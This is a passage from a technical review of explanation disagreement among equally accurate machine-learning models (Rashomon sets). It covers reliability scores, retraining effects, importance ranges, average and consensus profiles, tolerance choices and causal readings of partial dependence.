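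The model family can still affect the explanation. In the solar panel study, paired tests found no detectable difference in accuracy between logistic regression and any of the other six classifiers. One voltage reading had the largest average share across the seven models, at 23 per cent, but it ranked fifth in logistic regression, which relied mostly on rolling averages of power and current. The models being explained used default settings rather than tuned ones, so their accuracies may have differed more. The Rashomon Quartet also shows that families can differ even when every model uses the same numerical inputs and has the same MSE.

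### A reliability score for single explanations

Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, R(x), to identify the cases whose explanations depend on the model. It is the average rank correlation over all pairs of k models that give case x the same label:

R(x) = [2 / (k(k − 1))] · Σ (rank correlation between the attributions of models i and j)

The sum runs over all pairs of models. The study recommends reporting the explanation with confidence if the value is above 0.7 and treating it as tentative if the value is between 0.5 and 0.7. Below 0.5, it recommends against using any single model's explanation as the official reason.

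To test the score, Thackshanaramana calculated it from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed with them. The fifth model agreed in 89.2 per cent of cases with a score above 0.7, but in only 34.1 per cent of cases with a score below 0.5. The score therefore predicts agreement well for models like these. However, the thresholds came from the same data used to test them, and Thackshanaramana describes the score as a heuristic without formal guarantees.

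The score also depends on the mix of models. With the study's average correlations, one tree-based and one linear model give an R(x) of 0.42. The study's mix of four tree-based models and one linear model gives 0.57, and nine tree-based models with one linear model would give 0.62. An analyst could raise the score by adding more boosting programs, even though the linear model would still disagree with them as much. Averaging first within each family and then across families would prevent this.

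The study's worked example, a COMPAS defendant, contains an error. The study gives these attributions as shares of the total:

| Feature | XGBoost | Rank | Logistic regression | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 0.38 | 1 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Age | 0.24 | 2 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Charge degree | 0.18 | 3 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.11 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Sex | 0.09 | 5 | 0.16 | 3 |
| Race | 0 | 6 | 0.05 | 5 |

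The study names only five features for each model, but their shares add up to 1, so the sixth has a share of 0. The squared differences in rank add up to 12, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 12/(6 × 35) = 0.66, not the 0.30 that the study reports. By the study's own threshold of 0.5, these two explanations do not disagree substantially, although their main features still differ. The corrected value would raise the reported R(x) only from 0.38 to about 0.42, because this is one of ten pairs.

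### Retraining the same network

Neural networks can disagree even when they have the same design and the same training data. Müller and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of three tables of data, and 20 on a set of news articles. Within each dataset, the networks were trained on the same cases in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5 percentage points of the best.

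These networks' predictions were much closer than those of models that merely agree on labels. Müller and colleagues measured the distance between the networks' predicted probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, and the average ranged from 0.002 for the breast cancer data to 0.03 for the news articles. Even so, the networks' top features differed widely in nearly all comparisons. In about half of the settings, disagreement was notably higher when the signs of the attributions also had to match, so networks often relied on the same feature in opposite directions.

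The networks appeared much more alike on the tabular datasets, however, when their gradient-based attributions were compared by Euclidean distance. Correlated features may explain part of the disagreement about top features. The breast cancer data include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which are almost interchangeable, so networks can weight them in many different ways without changing their predictions.

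Apicella and colleagues separated three sources of randomness:

- the starting weights,
- the order in which the network sees the training data,
- dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step.

They trained pools of 100 networks in which only one of these factors varied, and other pools in which all three did. Across five datasets and four training batch sizes, this made 8,000 networks. Three of the datasets were tables of spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms, and two were image collections. They then compared attributions from four methods for pairs of networks that gave a case the same label.

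On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally had the least overlap in their top features. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout agreed more. When all three sources varied, the results were close to those for starting weights alone, which suggests that the starting weights cause most of the disagreement. On image data, the differences between the sources were much smaller. Apicella and colleagues used a different kind of network for images, so they could not tell whether the data or the network made the differences smaller.

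A larger Rashomon set did not mean less agreement. With the spoken letters and the smallest batch size, accuracy varied more among networks with different starting weights (a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points) than among those with different dropout (0.9). Fewer of the networks with different starting weights were within a fixed tolerance of the best, so their Rashomon set was smaller, but its members disagreed more about the features. On the image datasets, widening the tolerance from 0.1 to 3 percentage points admitted many more networks but hardly changed the average overlap.

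The same was true of labels. Apicella and colleagues counted the test cases on which at least two networks in a set gave different labels. Adding networks to a set cannot lower this number, but the larger sets made by varying data order or dropout had fewer such cases than the smaller sets made by varying the starting weights. The size of a Rashomon set is therefore a poor guide to how much its members' explanations differ.

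Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured the effect of retraining in another way. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two models an explanation came from, and defined

consistency = 1 − 2 · |accuracy of this classifier − 0.5|

Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. For networks that detect fluid in the lungs from 77,483 chest X-rays, the consistency across seeds was 33 per cent, so the classifier was right about 83 per cent of the time. Single networks that recognise handwritten digits had a consistency of 7 per cent or less. A combination of ten networks reached 22 per cent.

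This measure detects differences but doesn't show how large they are. Suppose a pixel in the corner of the image always receives an attribution of 0 from one model and 0.001 from the other. The classifier can distinguish the models every time, so the consistency is 0, even if all the other attributions are identical. Watson and colleagues chose the measure to detect small changes. Their maps of the X-ray differences are more informative, since they show changes in the lungs and heart as well as in the background. The X-ray result also comes from only six pairs of networks.

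### Training methods with a single solution

Support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible, had a consistency of 94 per cent in the same study. Their training has a single best solution, so the seed and the order of the data should make almost no difference. The high consistency therefore mostly shows that the same data lead to nearly the same model, as with XGBoost's seeds. Watson and colleagues conclude that support vector machines are immune to the problem, but the result does not show that other, equally accurate models would give the same explanation.

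For the first version of a study on logistic regression, dated December 2025, Bensmail repeatedly trained logistic regressions and random forests on breast cancer and COMPAS data and sorted their SHAP attributions into clusters. Bensmail reported several well-separated clusters even for logistic regressions trained on the same cases, and stated that variation in the models' settings did not explain them.

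However, the calculation could exaggerate tiny differences, because it subtracted the average explanation from each run's explanation and rescaled the remainder to length 1. A difference in the sixth decimal place could then count as much as a reversal of the ranking.

A revision from October 2026 compares the explanations without subtracting the average. It fits logistic regressions to the activity of 1,000 genes, using 100 different penalties on the squared weights, and explains each model on the same 200 patients. Bensmail notes that each penalty gives only one solution on the same data, so the models differ only because their penalties do. The LIME explanations fall into two groups, one for strong penalties and one for weak ones.

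Analysts who try different ranges of penalties can therefore report different genes, even though nothing in the training is random. Retraining with a new seed would not reveal this disagreement.

### Amount of training data

If models disagree because each has fitted the chance features of a small sample, more data should make their explanations more alike. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) tested this on five classification datasets. They tried 17 kinds of model on each dataset, kept the best three, and trained these on subsets that started at 16 cases and doubled in size. At each size, they refitted every model ten times on slightly different cases.

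They calculated how sample size correlated with the similarity between refits of the same model, and with the similarity between each model and a consensus, defined as the three models' average explanation at the largest sample size.

| Dataset | Cases | Correlation for refits | Correlation for consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 18,876 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Framingham heart study | 4,240 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
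| German credit | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Student | 100 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

With fewer than 128 cases, the explanations varied so much that Poiret and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from them without validation. On three datasets, the models clearly moved towards the consensus as the sample grew. The other two were the German credit data, whose outcomes no model learned to predict, and the Student data, which were so easy that the models were accurate and consistent almost from the start.

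The evidence is weaker than it looks. Poiret and colleagues report a significant correlation for refits on three datasets, but only the COMPAS result remains significant at the usual 5 per cent level after they correct for multiple tests. Measuring similarity to the consensus also biases the test towards their hypothesis. As the sample grows, each model approaches its own final explanation, which makes up a third of the consensus. Its similarity to the consensus would therefore tend to rise even if the three models settled on different explanations. Comparing the models directly with each other at each sample size is a better test.

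Agreement between models trained on a small sample can also be misleading. On the German credit data, models trained on very few cases had similar top features even though they predicted poorly. The similarity fell as the amount of training data increased, then rose again.

Hwang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training on more data reduces the effect of the seed. Retraining mattered less, relative to the choice of background rows, on their large datasets than on their small ones. But those datasets differ in more than size. Training the same models on increasingly large subsets of one dataset, with several seeds at each size, would isolate the effect of size.

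### How the causes combine

The comparison of three model families gives a rough idea of how much a difference in family adds to disagreement. Measured as 1 minus the rank correlation, disagreement is 0.45 between two neural networks and 0.49 between a neural network and a tree-based model. Retraining a network therefore produces about 90 per cent as much disagreement as replacing it with a tree-based model. Two tree-based models disagree about 60 per cent as much as a tree-based and a linear model do, and two linear models about 35 per cent as much. These percentages are only rough shares, because rank correlations are not additive and because the tree and linear pairs contain different algorithms, whereas the two neural networks have the same design.

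The average squared distance between the attributions of two model families can be split exactly into a part from the training seeds and a part from the difference between the families. The calculation is the same subtraction that removes the noise in explanations, but it uses models trained with different seeds instead of repeated explanations of one model. Suppose two networks with different seeds have an average squared distance of 0.06, and a boosted model without random sampling does not change with its seed. Each network's seed then contributes half of the 0.06, or 0.03. If the average squared distance between the networks and the boosted model is 0.05, then 0.03 comes from the network's seed and the remaining 0.02 from the difference between the families. An analyst needs only a few seeds of each family to estimate this, provided they use the same explanation method and background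 for both.

The variation due to the training sample shrinks as the sample grows, and the effect of the seed often shrinks too. The distance between the family averages may not shrink if one family cannot represent the true relation, as when a linear model is fit to a curved relation. If both families can represent it and training succeeds, their predictions converge to f⋆ on the data distribution, and their conditional attributions converge to those of f⋆.

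The marginal attributions of correlated features may still disagree, because they also depend on combinations that even a large sample may not contain.

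## What can be said across all good models

When several good models give conflicting explanations, an analyst can report on all of them instead of choosing one. A range gives a feature's lowest and highest importance among the good models. An average combines the models' profiles and is sometimes shown with a few strongly contrasting models. A consensus lists only the statements that hold in every good model.

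These reports can differ widely for the same data. In the earlier example, the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise with a variance of 1. Suppose the Rashomon set contains every linear model with an MSE of at most 1.05. The importance of a feature is the factor by which a model's MSE grows when the analyst shuffles that feature's column.

| Report | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of importance of x₁ | 1.5 to 5.1 | 1.0 to 13.6 |
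| Slope of the average PD profile for x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Consensus for a case where both features equal 2 | Each feature raises the prediction, but neither ranks above the other | The two features together raise the prediction |

The average profile is the same in both columns, but at a correlation of 0.99 the good models differ even on whether x₁ raises the prediction.

### Ranges of importance

Fisher and colleagues call this factor model reliance. A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set. At a correlation of 0.9, the model 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ relies least on x₁, because shuffling x₁ raises its MSE only from 1.05 to 1.6. The model 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ relies most on x₁, because shuffling x₁ raises its MSE from 1.05 to 5.4.

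If the lower end of the range is well above 1, every good model in the family relies on the feature. If the upper end is close to 1, no good model relies on it much, so an analyst can leave it out with little increase in error. Both conclusions hold whatever algorithm produced the model. A range from 1.0 to 13.6 supports neither, but it shows that some good model does not rely on x₁. The upper end is high because shuffling creates inputs unlike the real cases (off-distribution inputs). The model 2.58x₁ − 0.58x₂ has an MSE of 1.05 on real cases, where the two features are nearly equal, and an MSE of 14.3 after shuffling makes them differ.

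A range can also provide evidence about a model that outsiders cannot inspect. Fisher and colleagues fitted flexible models to the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and calculated how much a model could rely on race and sex and still predict the scores well. They conclude that race, sex and their potential proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their family relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

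Separate ranges do not show how the importance of one feature depends on that of another. At a correlation of 0.99, the ranges for x₁ and x₂ both start at about 1.0 because a good model can rely very little on either one, but a model that uses neither has an MSE of about 5. *Variable Importance Clouds* proposes recording the importance of every feature in each good model and plotting these values as a cloud of points, two features at a time. In this example the cloud slopes downwards, because models that rely less on x₁ rely more on x₂. An upward slope would mean that good models rely heavily on one feature only if they also rely on the other.

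In 2023, Donnelly and colleagues introduced the Rashomon Importance Distribution, which also accounts for sampling uncertainty. The method resamples the data many times, finds the Rashomon set for each sample, and records the share of models in which a feature's importance falls below each possible value. This supports statements such as "the importance exceeds this value in 90 per cent of good models". Such percentages depend on whether the analyst counts every decision tree or counts trees that compute the same function only once. The two totals differed widely for McTavish and colleagues' COMPAS trees.

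Model class reliance is easy to calculate for linear models with squared error, but Fisher and colleagues describe calculating it for neural networks as an open problem. Kobylińska and colleagues cite later extensions to random forests and sparse decision trees.

### Average profiles

Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, averaged the PD profiles of good models for 35 regression datasets. They call the result a Rashomon PD profile. For each dataset, an automated program trained between 2 and 22 models in up to six minutes. The researchers then:

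1. kept the models whose RMSE was within 5 per cent of the lowest,
2. calculated each model's PD profile for a feature and averaged these profiles,
3. drew models from the set at random with replacement, averaged their profiles, and repeated this many times to get a confidence interval around the average.

Their main measure is the coverage rate, the share of the best model's own profile that lies inside this interval. Six datasets had only one good model. The coverage rate was below 70 per cent in 15 of the other 29.

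The clearest conflict was in data on forest fires, where 21 of the 22 models were within 5 per cent of the best. Predicted damage fell slightly with temperature in the best model but rose clearly in the average profile, and the coverage rate for temperature was 30 per cent. In data on the energy efficiency of buildings, the best model's profile for surface area stayed close to the average, with a coverage rate of 90 per cent.

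However, the coverage rate is a poor measure of disagreement between models, because the interval describes uncertainty about their average rather than their spread. With k models, a 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96/√k standard deviations of the individual profiles on each side of the average. If the best model were a random member of the set, its profile would lie inside the interval about 67 per cent of the time with 4 models, 49 per cent with 9 and 33 per cent with 21, however similar the models were. With two or three models, the interval normally runs from the lowest profile to the highest, so it almost always contains the best model's profile. Eight datasets had two or three models, and all eight had a coverage rate of at least 96 per cent.

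Cavus and colleagues also found lower coverage where a larger share of the trained models was good (rank correlation −0.53), which they attribute to greater diversity among the models. But the interval also narrows as the number of good models grows, which would lower coverage even if diversity stayed the same. Plotting every model's profile would show the disagreement directly.

An average profile is still useful as an estimate of the true one. At any value of the feature,

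squared error of the average profile = average squared error of the profiles − variance of the profiles

so the average is never worse than its members are on average, and it gains most when their errors differ. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles* (2026) extends the work to classification and tests it on synthetic data with known profiles. The regression tests used three formulas at three levels of noise, with 10,000 cases each. The average profile was closer to the truth than the best model's profile in all nine settings. The gain was large for the first formula with little noise (a mean distance of 0.105 compared with 0.218) but tiny for the third (0.109 compared with 0.111).

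This supports using the average to estimate the true effect, but not to describe the individual models. If half the models have a slope of 1 and the other half a slope of −1, the average profile is flat, although no model has a flat profile.

### Searching for contrasting models

Kobylińska and colleagues developed an algorithm, Rashomon_DETECT, to find the models that an average hides. The analyst chooses a tolerance, a measure of the difference between two profiles (such as the PDI) and the number of models to select. The algorithm then:

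1. keeps the models whose performance is within the tolerance of the reference model, usually the best one,
2. calculates every model's profile for every feature,
3. selects the reference model first,
4. adds the model that differs most from those already selected, on average over these models and all features, and repeats this step until it has enough models.

The method arose from a study of hemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis, a rare and often fatal syndrome of extreme inflammation. The data covered 19 variables for 101 adult patients, and the models predicted who would survive for six months. Kobylińska and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died. The best model, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.81 on the test data. Five other forests and four boosted models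 scored above 0.77 and formed the rest of the Rashomon set.

The algorithm selected the best forest and two boosted models. Their profiles differed most for the number of platelets, which help blood to clot, and for the clotting time in a standard test. All three models reflected the danger of bleeding at very low platelet counts. Above that level, the forest's profile soon flattened, while the boosted models' predictions continued to vary with the count. The boosted models also predicted a 70 to 80 per cent chance of survival for patients with a normal clotting time, but less than 60 per cent when clotting took longer than about 40 seconds. Kobylińska and colleagues consider the boosted models better on clotting time, because slow clotting may reflect a higher risk of life-threatening bleeding.

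A sample this small cannot establish that the models perform equally well. Kobylińska and colleagues do not report the size of the test set, but suppose it had 30 patients, half of whom survived. The AUC would then be based on 15 × 15 = 225 pairs of patients, and a difference of 0.04 would be nine pairs. Each patient belongs to 15 pairs, so ranking one patient differently could change which of two models scores higher. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for an AUC of 0.81 would run from about 0.65 to 0.97.

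Even a paired comparison on the same patients would be inconclusive. If the two AUC estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the interval for a measured difference of 0.04 would run from about −0.06 to 0.14, so the second model could be slightly better or much worse than the first. To show that two models with equal measured AUCs truly differ by less than 0.04, the researchers would need about 190 test patients, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset contains.

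The data in this case cannot rule out either description of clotting time. That is a good reason for doctors to examine both, but it is not evidence that both are equally accurate. Some of the difference between them may also be noise, because the algorithm selects the most extreme profiles and each model was trained on fewer than 101 patients.

### Statements on which every good model agrees

Laberge and colleagues report a statement about a prediction only if it is true of every model in the Rashomon set. They check whether the prediction is above or below average, whether each feature raises or lowers it, and which of two features has the larger attribution. They compare the sizes of two attributions only if each has the same sign in every model. These comparisons give a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs of features unranked.

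Their first example has four features, two of which, x₁ and x₂, have a correlation of 0.75. The outcome is

y = −8 · cos(x₁ − x₂) · cos(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5x₃ + noise

and x₄ has no effect. They trained five neural networks on 1,000 cases. The networks had test RMSEs between 0.47 and 0.62, compared with a standard deviation of 4.91 for the outcome. The researchers then explained the prediction for a case in which all four features equal π/2.

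The correct attributions are easy to calculate because the product of cosines equals (cos 2x₁ + cos 2x₂)/2, which makes the function additive. They are about 4.54 for both x₁ and x₂, 2.36 for x₃ and 0 for x₄. Averaging the networks gives a different picture:

| Feature | Correct attribution | Attribution in the average network | Average rank (3 is most important) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4.54 | 3.90 | 2.2 |
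| x₂ | 4.54 | 4.65 | 2.8 |
| x₃ | 2.36 | 2.23 | 1.0 |
| x₄ | 0 | −0.15 | 0.0 |

Both averages rank x₂ above x₁, although the two features play identical roles. Four of the five networks ranked them this way and outweighed the fifth, which ranked x₁ above x₂ and had the second-lowest error. The average network produced the false ranking even though its RMSE of 0.42 was lower than that of any single network. The consensus ranks x₁ and x₂ above x₃ but does not rank them against each other, and it omits x₄ because its sign differs between networks. All of this fits the correct attributions.

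Laberge and colleagues prove that any ranking in the consensus also appears in both kinds of average. The consensus therefore contradicts neither average and omits only the rankings on which good models disagree.

The house-price study used the closed form for ellipsoids to check every good additive model instead of a handful. The data covered 1,446 houses, each with the 15 features kept by the selection described earlier. Four features could have curved effects, and the others had linear effects. Test error did not differ significantly between curves of degree 1, 2 and 3.

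The cheapest house sold for $52,000, and the good models' predictions for it ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. In all of them, poor materials and a very small first floor were among the main reasons for the low prediction. The lack of a garage lowered the prediction in the least-squares model but raised it in some other good models, so it does not appear in the partial order. For the house with the third-highest price, the quality of materials ranked first in every good model. The areas of the first floor, second floor and garage all mattered too, but their order varied between models.

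### The choice of tolerance

Every one of these reports depends on which models count as good. A larger tolerance can only widen a range and remove statements from a consensus. Laberge and colleagues measure the second effect with a utility curve:

utility = number of statements on which all good models agree / number of statements that a single model would provide

A single model with d features gives d signs and d(d − 1)/2 comparisons for each case, or 120 statements for a house with 15 features. In the example with five networks, the consensus contains three signs and two comparisons, which is 5 of the 10 possible statements, so its utility is 0.5.

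For the houses, they plotted utility against the tolerance and chose a point just after a steep fall, where a slightly larger tolerance would remove few more statements. They also chose curves of degree 2 because their utility fell most slowly. These choices make the report stable, but they do not show that the models inside the tolerance are good enough or that those outside are too poor. Choosing a model family by its utility also favours families whose members agree, whether or not they are right.

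They describe the tolerance of 200 as $200, although their loss is in squared dollars. The tolerance presumably applies to the RMSE, because 200 squared dollars would allow the prediction for any house in the training data to change by at most about $540. An increase of $200 in RMSE seems negligible for houses that cost $50,000 to $500,000, but it allows predictions to differ considerably. If the lowest RMSE were $30,000, a model with an RMSE of $30,200 could have predictions that typically differ from the best model's by about $3,500.

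Fisher and colleagues offer a statistical basis for the choice. Suppose that an analyst wants the range of some quantity, such as a weight, over all models within ε of the reference model in the population. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the range in the sample contains this range if the analyst raises the tolerance to

ε + 2B · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where B is the largest possible difference in loss between a model and the reference model on any one case. If B is 1, δ is 0.05 and there are 1,000 cases, this adds 0.086 to the tolerance. For models with an MSE of 0.125, that is an increase of 69 per cent. Reducing the addition to 5 per cent of the MSE would take about 190,000 cases. Because such guarantees are so conservative, Fisher and colleagues use them mainly to justify ranges from a sample as reasonable estimates.

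When the noise is normal, a tolerance of 3.84σ²/n gives the usual 95 per cent interval for a single weight in the best linear model. With 1,000 cases, this is about 0.4 per cent of the noise variance. Cavus and colleagues allow much more, since their 5 per cent slack in RMSE is more than 10 per cent of the MSE. The smaller tolerance suits an analyst who wants to know what the best model looks like, rather than what other people's acceptable models might look like, which calls for the larger one.

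In *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026) drew 100 random samples from a survey of 34,646 people, trained a random forest on each and compared the forests' profiles. They chose a learning method instead of a performance threshold, so all 100 models are forests. The comparison shows whether the risk of symptoms peaks in the early morning in every sample, but not whether it would in another kind of model.

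An analyst can also report the tolerance at which each statement fails, so that readers can apply their own standard for a good model. In a linear model, the sign of a weight becomes uncertain when the tolerance reaches the increase in MSE from leaving out its feature and refitting. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the statement that x₁ raises the prediction fails at a tolerance of 0.19 when the correlation is 0.9, and at 0.02 when it is 0.99.

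### Models missing from the set

Most model families have too many members to check every one. For example, ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ decision trees of depth 4 (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024, *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*). Researchers therefore usually work with a sample of good models rather than the whole Rashomon set.

A sample of good models can prove that a conflict exists, since two with opposite profiles are enough. A sample is much weaker evidence of agreement. Its range can be narrower than the range across all good models but never wider, and its consensus can include statements that are false for a good model outside the sample. If 20 randomly trained models all agree, up to 14 per cent of the models that the same procedure produces could still disagree, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With five models, the figure is 45 per cent.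 If five networks each ranked x₁ and x₂ at random, all five rankings would match one time in 16.

Random retraining also leaves out models that the learning method rarely or never produces. In a study of incomes, Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 decision trees and considered every random forest made of at least 798 of them. The range of an attribution across these forests is quick to calculate, because its lowest value is the average of the 798 smallest attributions among the trees and its highest is the average of the 798 largest. Although the number of forests is huge, the search is narrow, because any two forests share at least 596 trees.

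For one woman with a low predicted income, sex had an attribution close to zero in all the forests. Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could use this in court to argue that none of its models could have relied on sex. The evidence supports that argument only for forests built from those trees. The models also had another source of information about sex, a family relationship feature whose categories include "husband" and "wife".

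*VAR* (Iin, 2025) cites methods that enumerate the Rashomon set, the complete set of good models, for decision trees and additive models. Where enumeration is not possible, an analyst can test a statement by searching directly for a good model that violates it, which is a stricter test than retraining at random.

### When one model disagrees

A strict consensus report includes a statement only if it holds for every good model. If 999 models rank income above age and one ranks age above income, the report leaves the two features unranked. If the model family is flexible enough or the tolerance is high enough, the report may contain no statements.

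Laberge and colleagues reply that the one dissenting model also meets the analyst's standard for a good model, so it is a real counterexample. If it is less accurate than the others, a slightly lower tolerance would exclude it. They also give a technical reason for requiring unanimity. Suppose three models rank three features as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three models rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so the majority ranking is circular. Requiring 90 per cent agreement still allows circular rankings among ten features.

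In the income study, requiring all models to agree still left 54 per cent of the possible statements in the consensus. A stricter alternative to majority voting is to report the consensus along with the share of models on each side of each contested pair. The shares need not form a ranking, and they show whether one model disagrees or half of them do.

A feature may matter even when its effect differs between good models. Laberge and colleagues fitted models to COMPAS scores and compared a 22-year-old Black man with a score of 6 to a 54-year-old white man with a score of 3. In every model within a tolerance of 2 per cent, age was the main reason for the difference. Race raised the younger man's score in the best-fitting model but lowered it in others, so the fitted models do not settle whether COMPAS takes race into account. They used seven features, whereas COMPAS uses 137.

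### Biases that all good models share

If the family contains f⋆, the best possible predictor, then f⋆ belongs to the population Rashomon set at every tolerance. Anything true of every model in that set is therefore true of f⋆. This is the main justification for relying on a consensus, and it fails when the family does not contain f⋆.

In the earlier example f⋆ = x₁² + x₂, x₁ has no linear relation to the outcome. If the noise variance is 1, shuffling x₁ raises the MSE of f⋆ from 1 to 5, so its model reliance on x₁ is 5. But shuffling x₁ does not change the MSE of any linear model, so both ends of the model class reliance range for x₁ among good linear models are exactly 1. An analyst who considered only linear models would conclude that x₁ is dispensable, and neither more data nor a complete search of those models would correct the mistake.

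Real data can show signs of an error that all the good models share. The house with the third-highest price sold for $466,000, but the good models' predictions ranged from $350,000 to $415,000, at least $51,000 too low. Their agreement about the reasons for the high price therefore leaves part of that price unexplained.

Adding model families to the set is a partial remedy. Fisher and colleagues note that one set can combine several kinds of model, such as linear models and small decision trees. In the example with x₁², a small tree that split on x₁ at both a low and a high value would have a much lower MSE than any linear model. Unless the tolerance was large, the linear models would then drop out of the set, and the false conclusion about x₁ would disappear. But adding families cannot correct an error that comes from the data, such as an unrecorded feature.

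## What a conflict of explanations shows about the model and about the world

Good models can all give the same explanation even when it is false about the world. They can also give conflicting explanations that are each correct about the model being explained.

### What follows from a conflict

Three things are true of models A and B, which predict the rents of the four flats:

1. They have the same MSE.
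2. Each explanation describes its own model correctly.
3. The explanations differ.

The conflict shows that models A and B are different functions, since identical functions have the same PD profiles and Shapley attributions. Both explanations can still be right, because predicted rent does rise with the number of rooms in model A and does not depend on it in model B.

The explanations contradict each other only if the analyst also reads them as claims about how actual rents depend on the number of rooms. In that case, the steep profile and the flat one cannot both be right, and both are wrong if each room really adds $100. The models' equal MSE does not help the analyst choose between them.

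Sometimes there is no true profile for either explanation to match. The true profile is that of f⋆, the best possible predictor, and Molnar and colleagues point out that f⋆ is undefined for combinations of feature values that never occur. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, no case has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, so the data give no basis for calling the profile of the model x₁ right and that of the model x₂ wrong.

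When two equally accurate models have conflicting conditional attributions, the size of the conflict sets a minimum for their excess error. By the 4r² bound, each model's excess error must be at least a quarter of the mean squared difference between their attributions, summed over all features. For the models 2x₁ and 2x₂ at a correlation of 0.9, this sum is 0.48, so each must have an excess error of at least 0.12, and the actual value is 0.2. A conflict between marginal attributions sets no such minimum, because it can occur even when both models predict every real case perfectly.

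### Partial dependence as an estimate of the true profile

Reading a profile as a claim about the world is justified if it estimates the true profile well. Molnar and colleagues prove that profiles equal the true one on average when the learning method is unbiased, meaning that its predictions, averaged over many training sets, equal f⋆. The proof swaps the order of two averages, so the average of the models' profiles is the profile of the average model, and the average model is f⋆.

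In practice, they recommend training about 15 models on resampled data and averaging the profiles. They estimate the variance of this average as

(1/m + n₂/n₁) · variance of the m profiles

where m is the number of models and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of training and test cases. The term n₂/n₁ is a rough correction for the fact that resampled training sets share many cases, which makes the models more alike than models trained on fresh data. In simulations, intervals meant to contain the learning method's expected profile 95 per cent of the time did so only 33 to 59 per cent of the time without the correction, and 80 to 98 per cent with it.

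One example uses 918 records from a heart disease database. In a single random forest, the predicted risk rose with age and had a small bump in middle age. Averaging over 15 refits preserved the rise but smoothed the bump, so part of the bump came from the particular fit. Cholesterol was among the three most important features in the single forest, but two other features ranked above it in the refits.

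But refitting a forest gives information only about forests. The forest had a Brier score (the MSE of its predicted probabilities) of 0.125, and a logistic regression had 0.130. If the two models' probabilities typically differ by 0.15, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 0.0035, so the models could be equally good. Intervals from the refitted forests would not show whether logistic regression gives a different profile for age. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that the bias of a learning method is hard to test. This bias can come from the model family, penalties or feature selection.

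A conflict between model families can reveal such a bias. If two families have clearly different average profiles over many refits, at least one method is biased, because the averages cannot both equal the true profile. A conflict that disappears after averaging came from the variance of training.

In the simulations of Heiß and colleagues, averaging over the training data caused negligible bias, although some analysts avoid those data because the model may have overfitted them. Having more rows to average over mattered more than this bias, especially for accumulated local effects. Cross-validation also reduced the variance from training.

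### When a profile has a causal meaning

Even a perfect estimate of the true profile only summarises how outcomes vary in the data. It doesn't necessarily show what would happen if someone changed the feature. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the PD formula is the same as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, a formula for the effect of an intervention:

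average outcome if x₁ is set to v = ∫ E[y | x₁ = v, c] p(c) dc

The right side is the PD profile of f⋆. It equals the left side if none of the other features c is an effect of x₁ and together they block every "back-door" path between x₁ and the outcome, which roughly means that they account for all common causes of the two. An analyst therefore needs an accurate model and knowledge of the causal structure, which a low test error does not provide.

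Suppose raising x₁ by 1 also raises x₂ by 1, and the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise. The true PD profile for x₁ has a slope of 1, but an intervention that raises x₁ by 1 raises the outcome by 2 because x₂ also rises. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that PD plots show natural direct effects, which are the changes in a model's output when the other features keep the values they had before the intervention. It proposes a separate plot for the total effect, but that plot requires an explicit causal model. The same model can therefore have two correct profiles with different slopes.

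A cause missing from the data can produce the same misleading pattern in every good model. Zhao and Hastie describe a 2015 study by Caruana and colleagues, in which an algorithm learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. If the features don't include this treatment, any model that predicts the data well will tend to show the same pattern, and test data from the same hospitals would confirm it. But a doctor who relied on the pattern to send asthma patients home would put them in danger.

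Zhao and Hastie also fitted three kinds of tree-based model to house prices in 506 areas around Boston and compared the profiles for nitric oxides, a form of air pollution. In all three, predicted prices hardly changed until pollution reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, then dropped, although one profile, from a Bayesian model, behaved oddly just below that level. The agreement suggests that the drop does not depend on which of the three methods is used. A causal reading also assumes that pollution does not affect any of the other features and that these features block all back-door paths. Zhao and Hastie describe such assumptions as their own subjective judgement and leave open whether the drop is causal.

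If two good models give conflicting effects for x₁, an experiment that changes x₁ alone can decide between them. Zhao and Hastie recommend using profiles to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing them with a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Four responses to conflicting explanations

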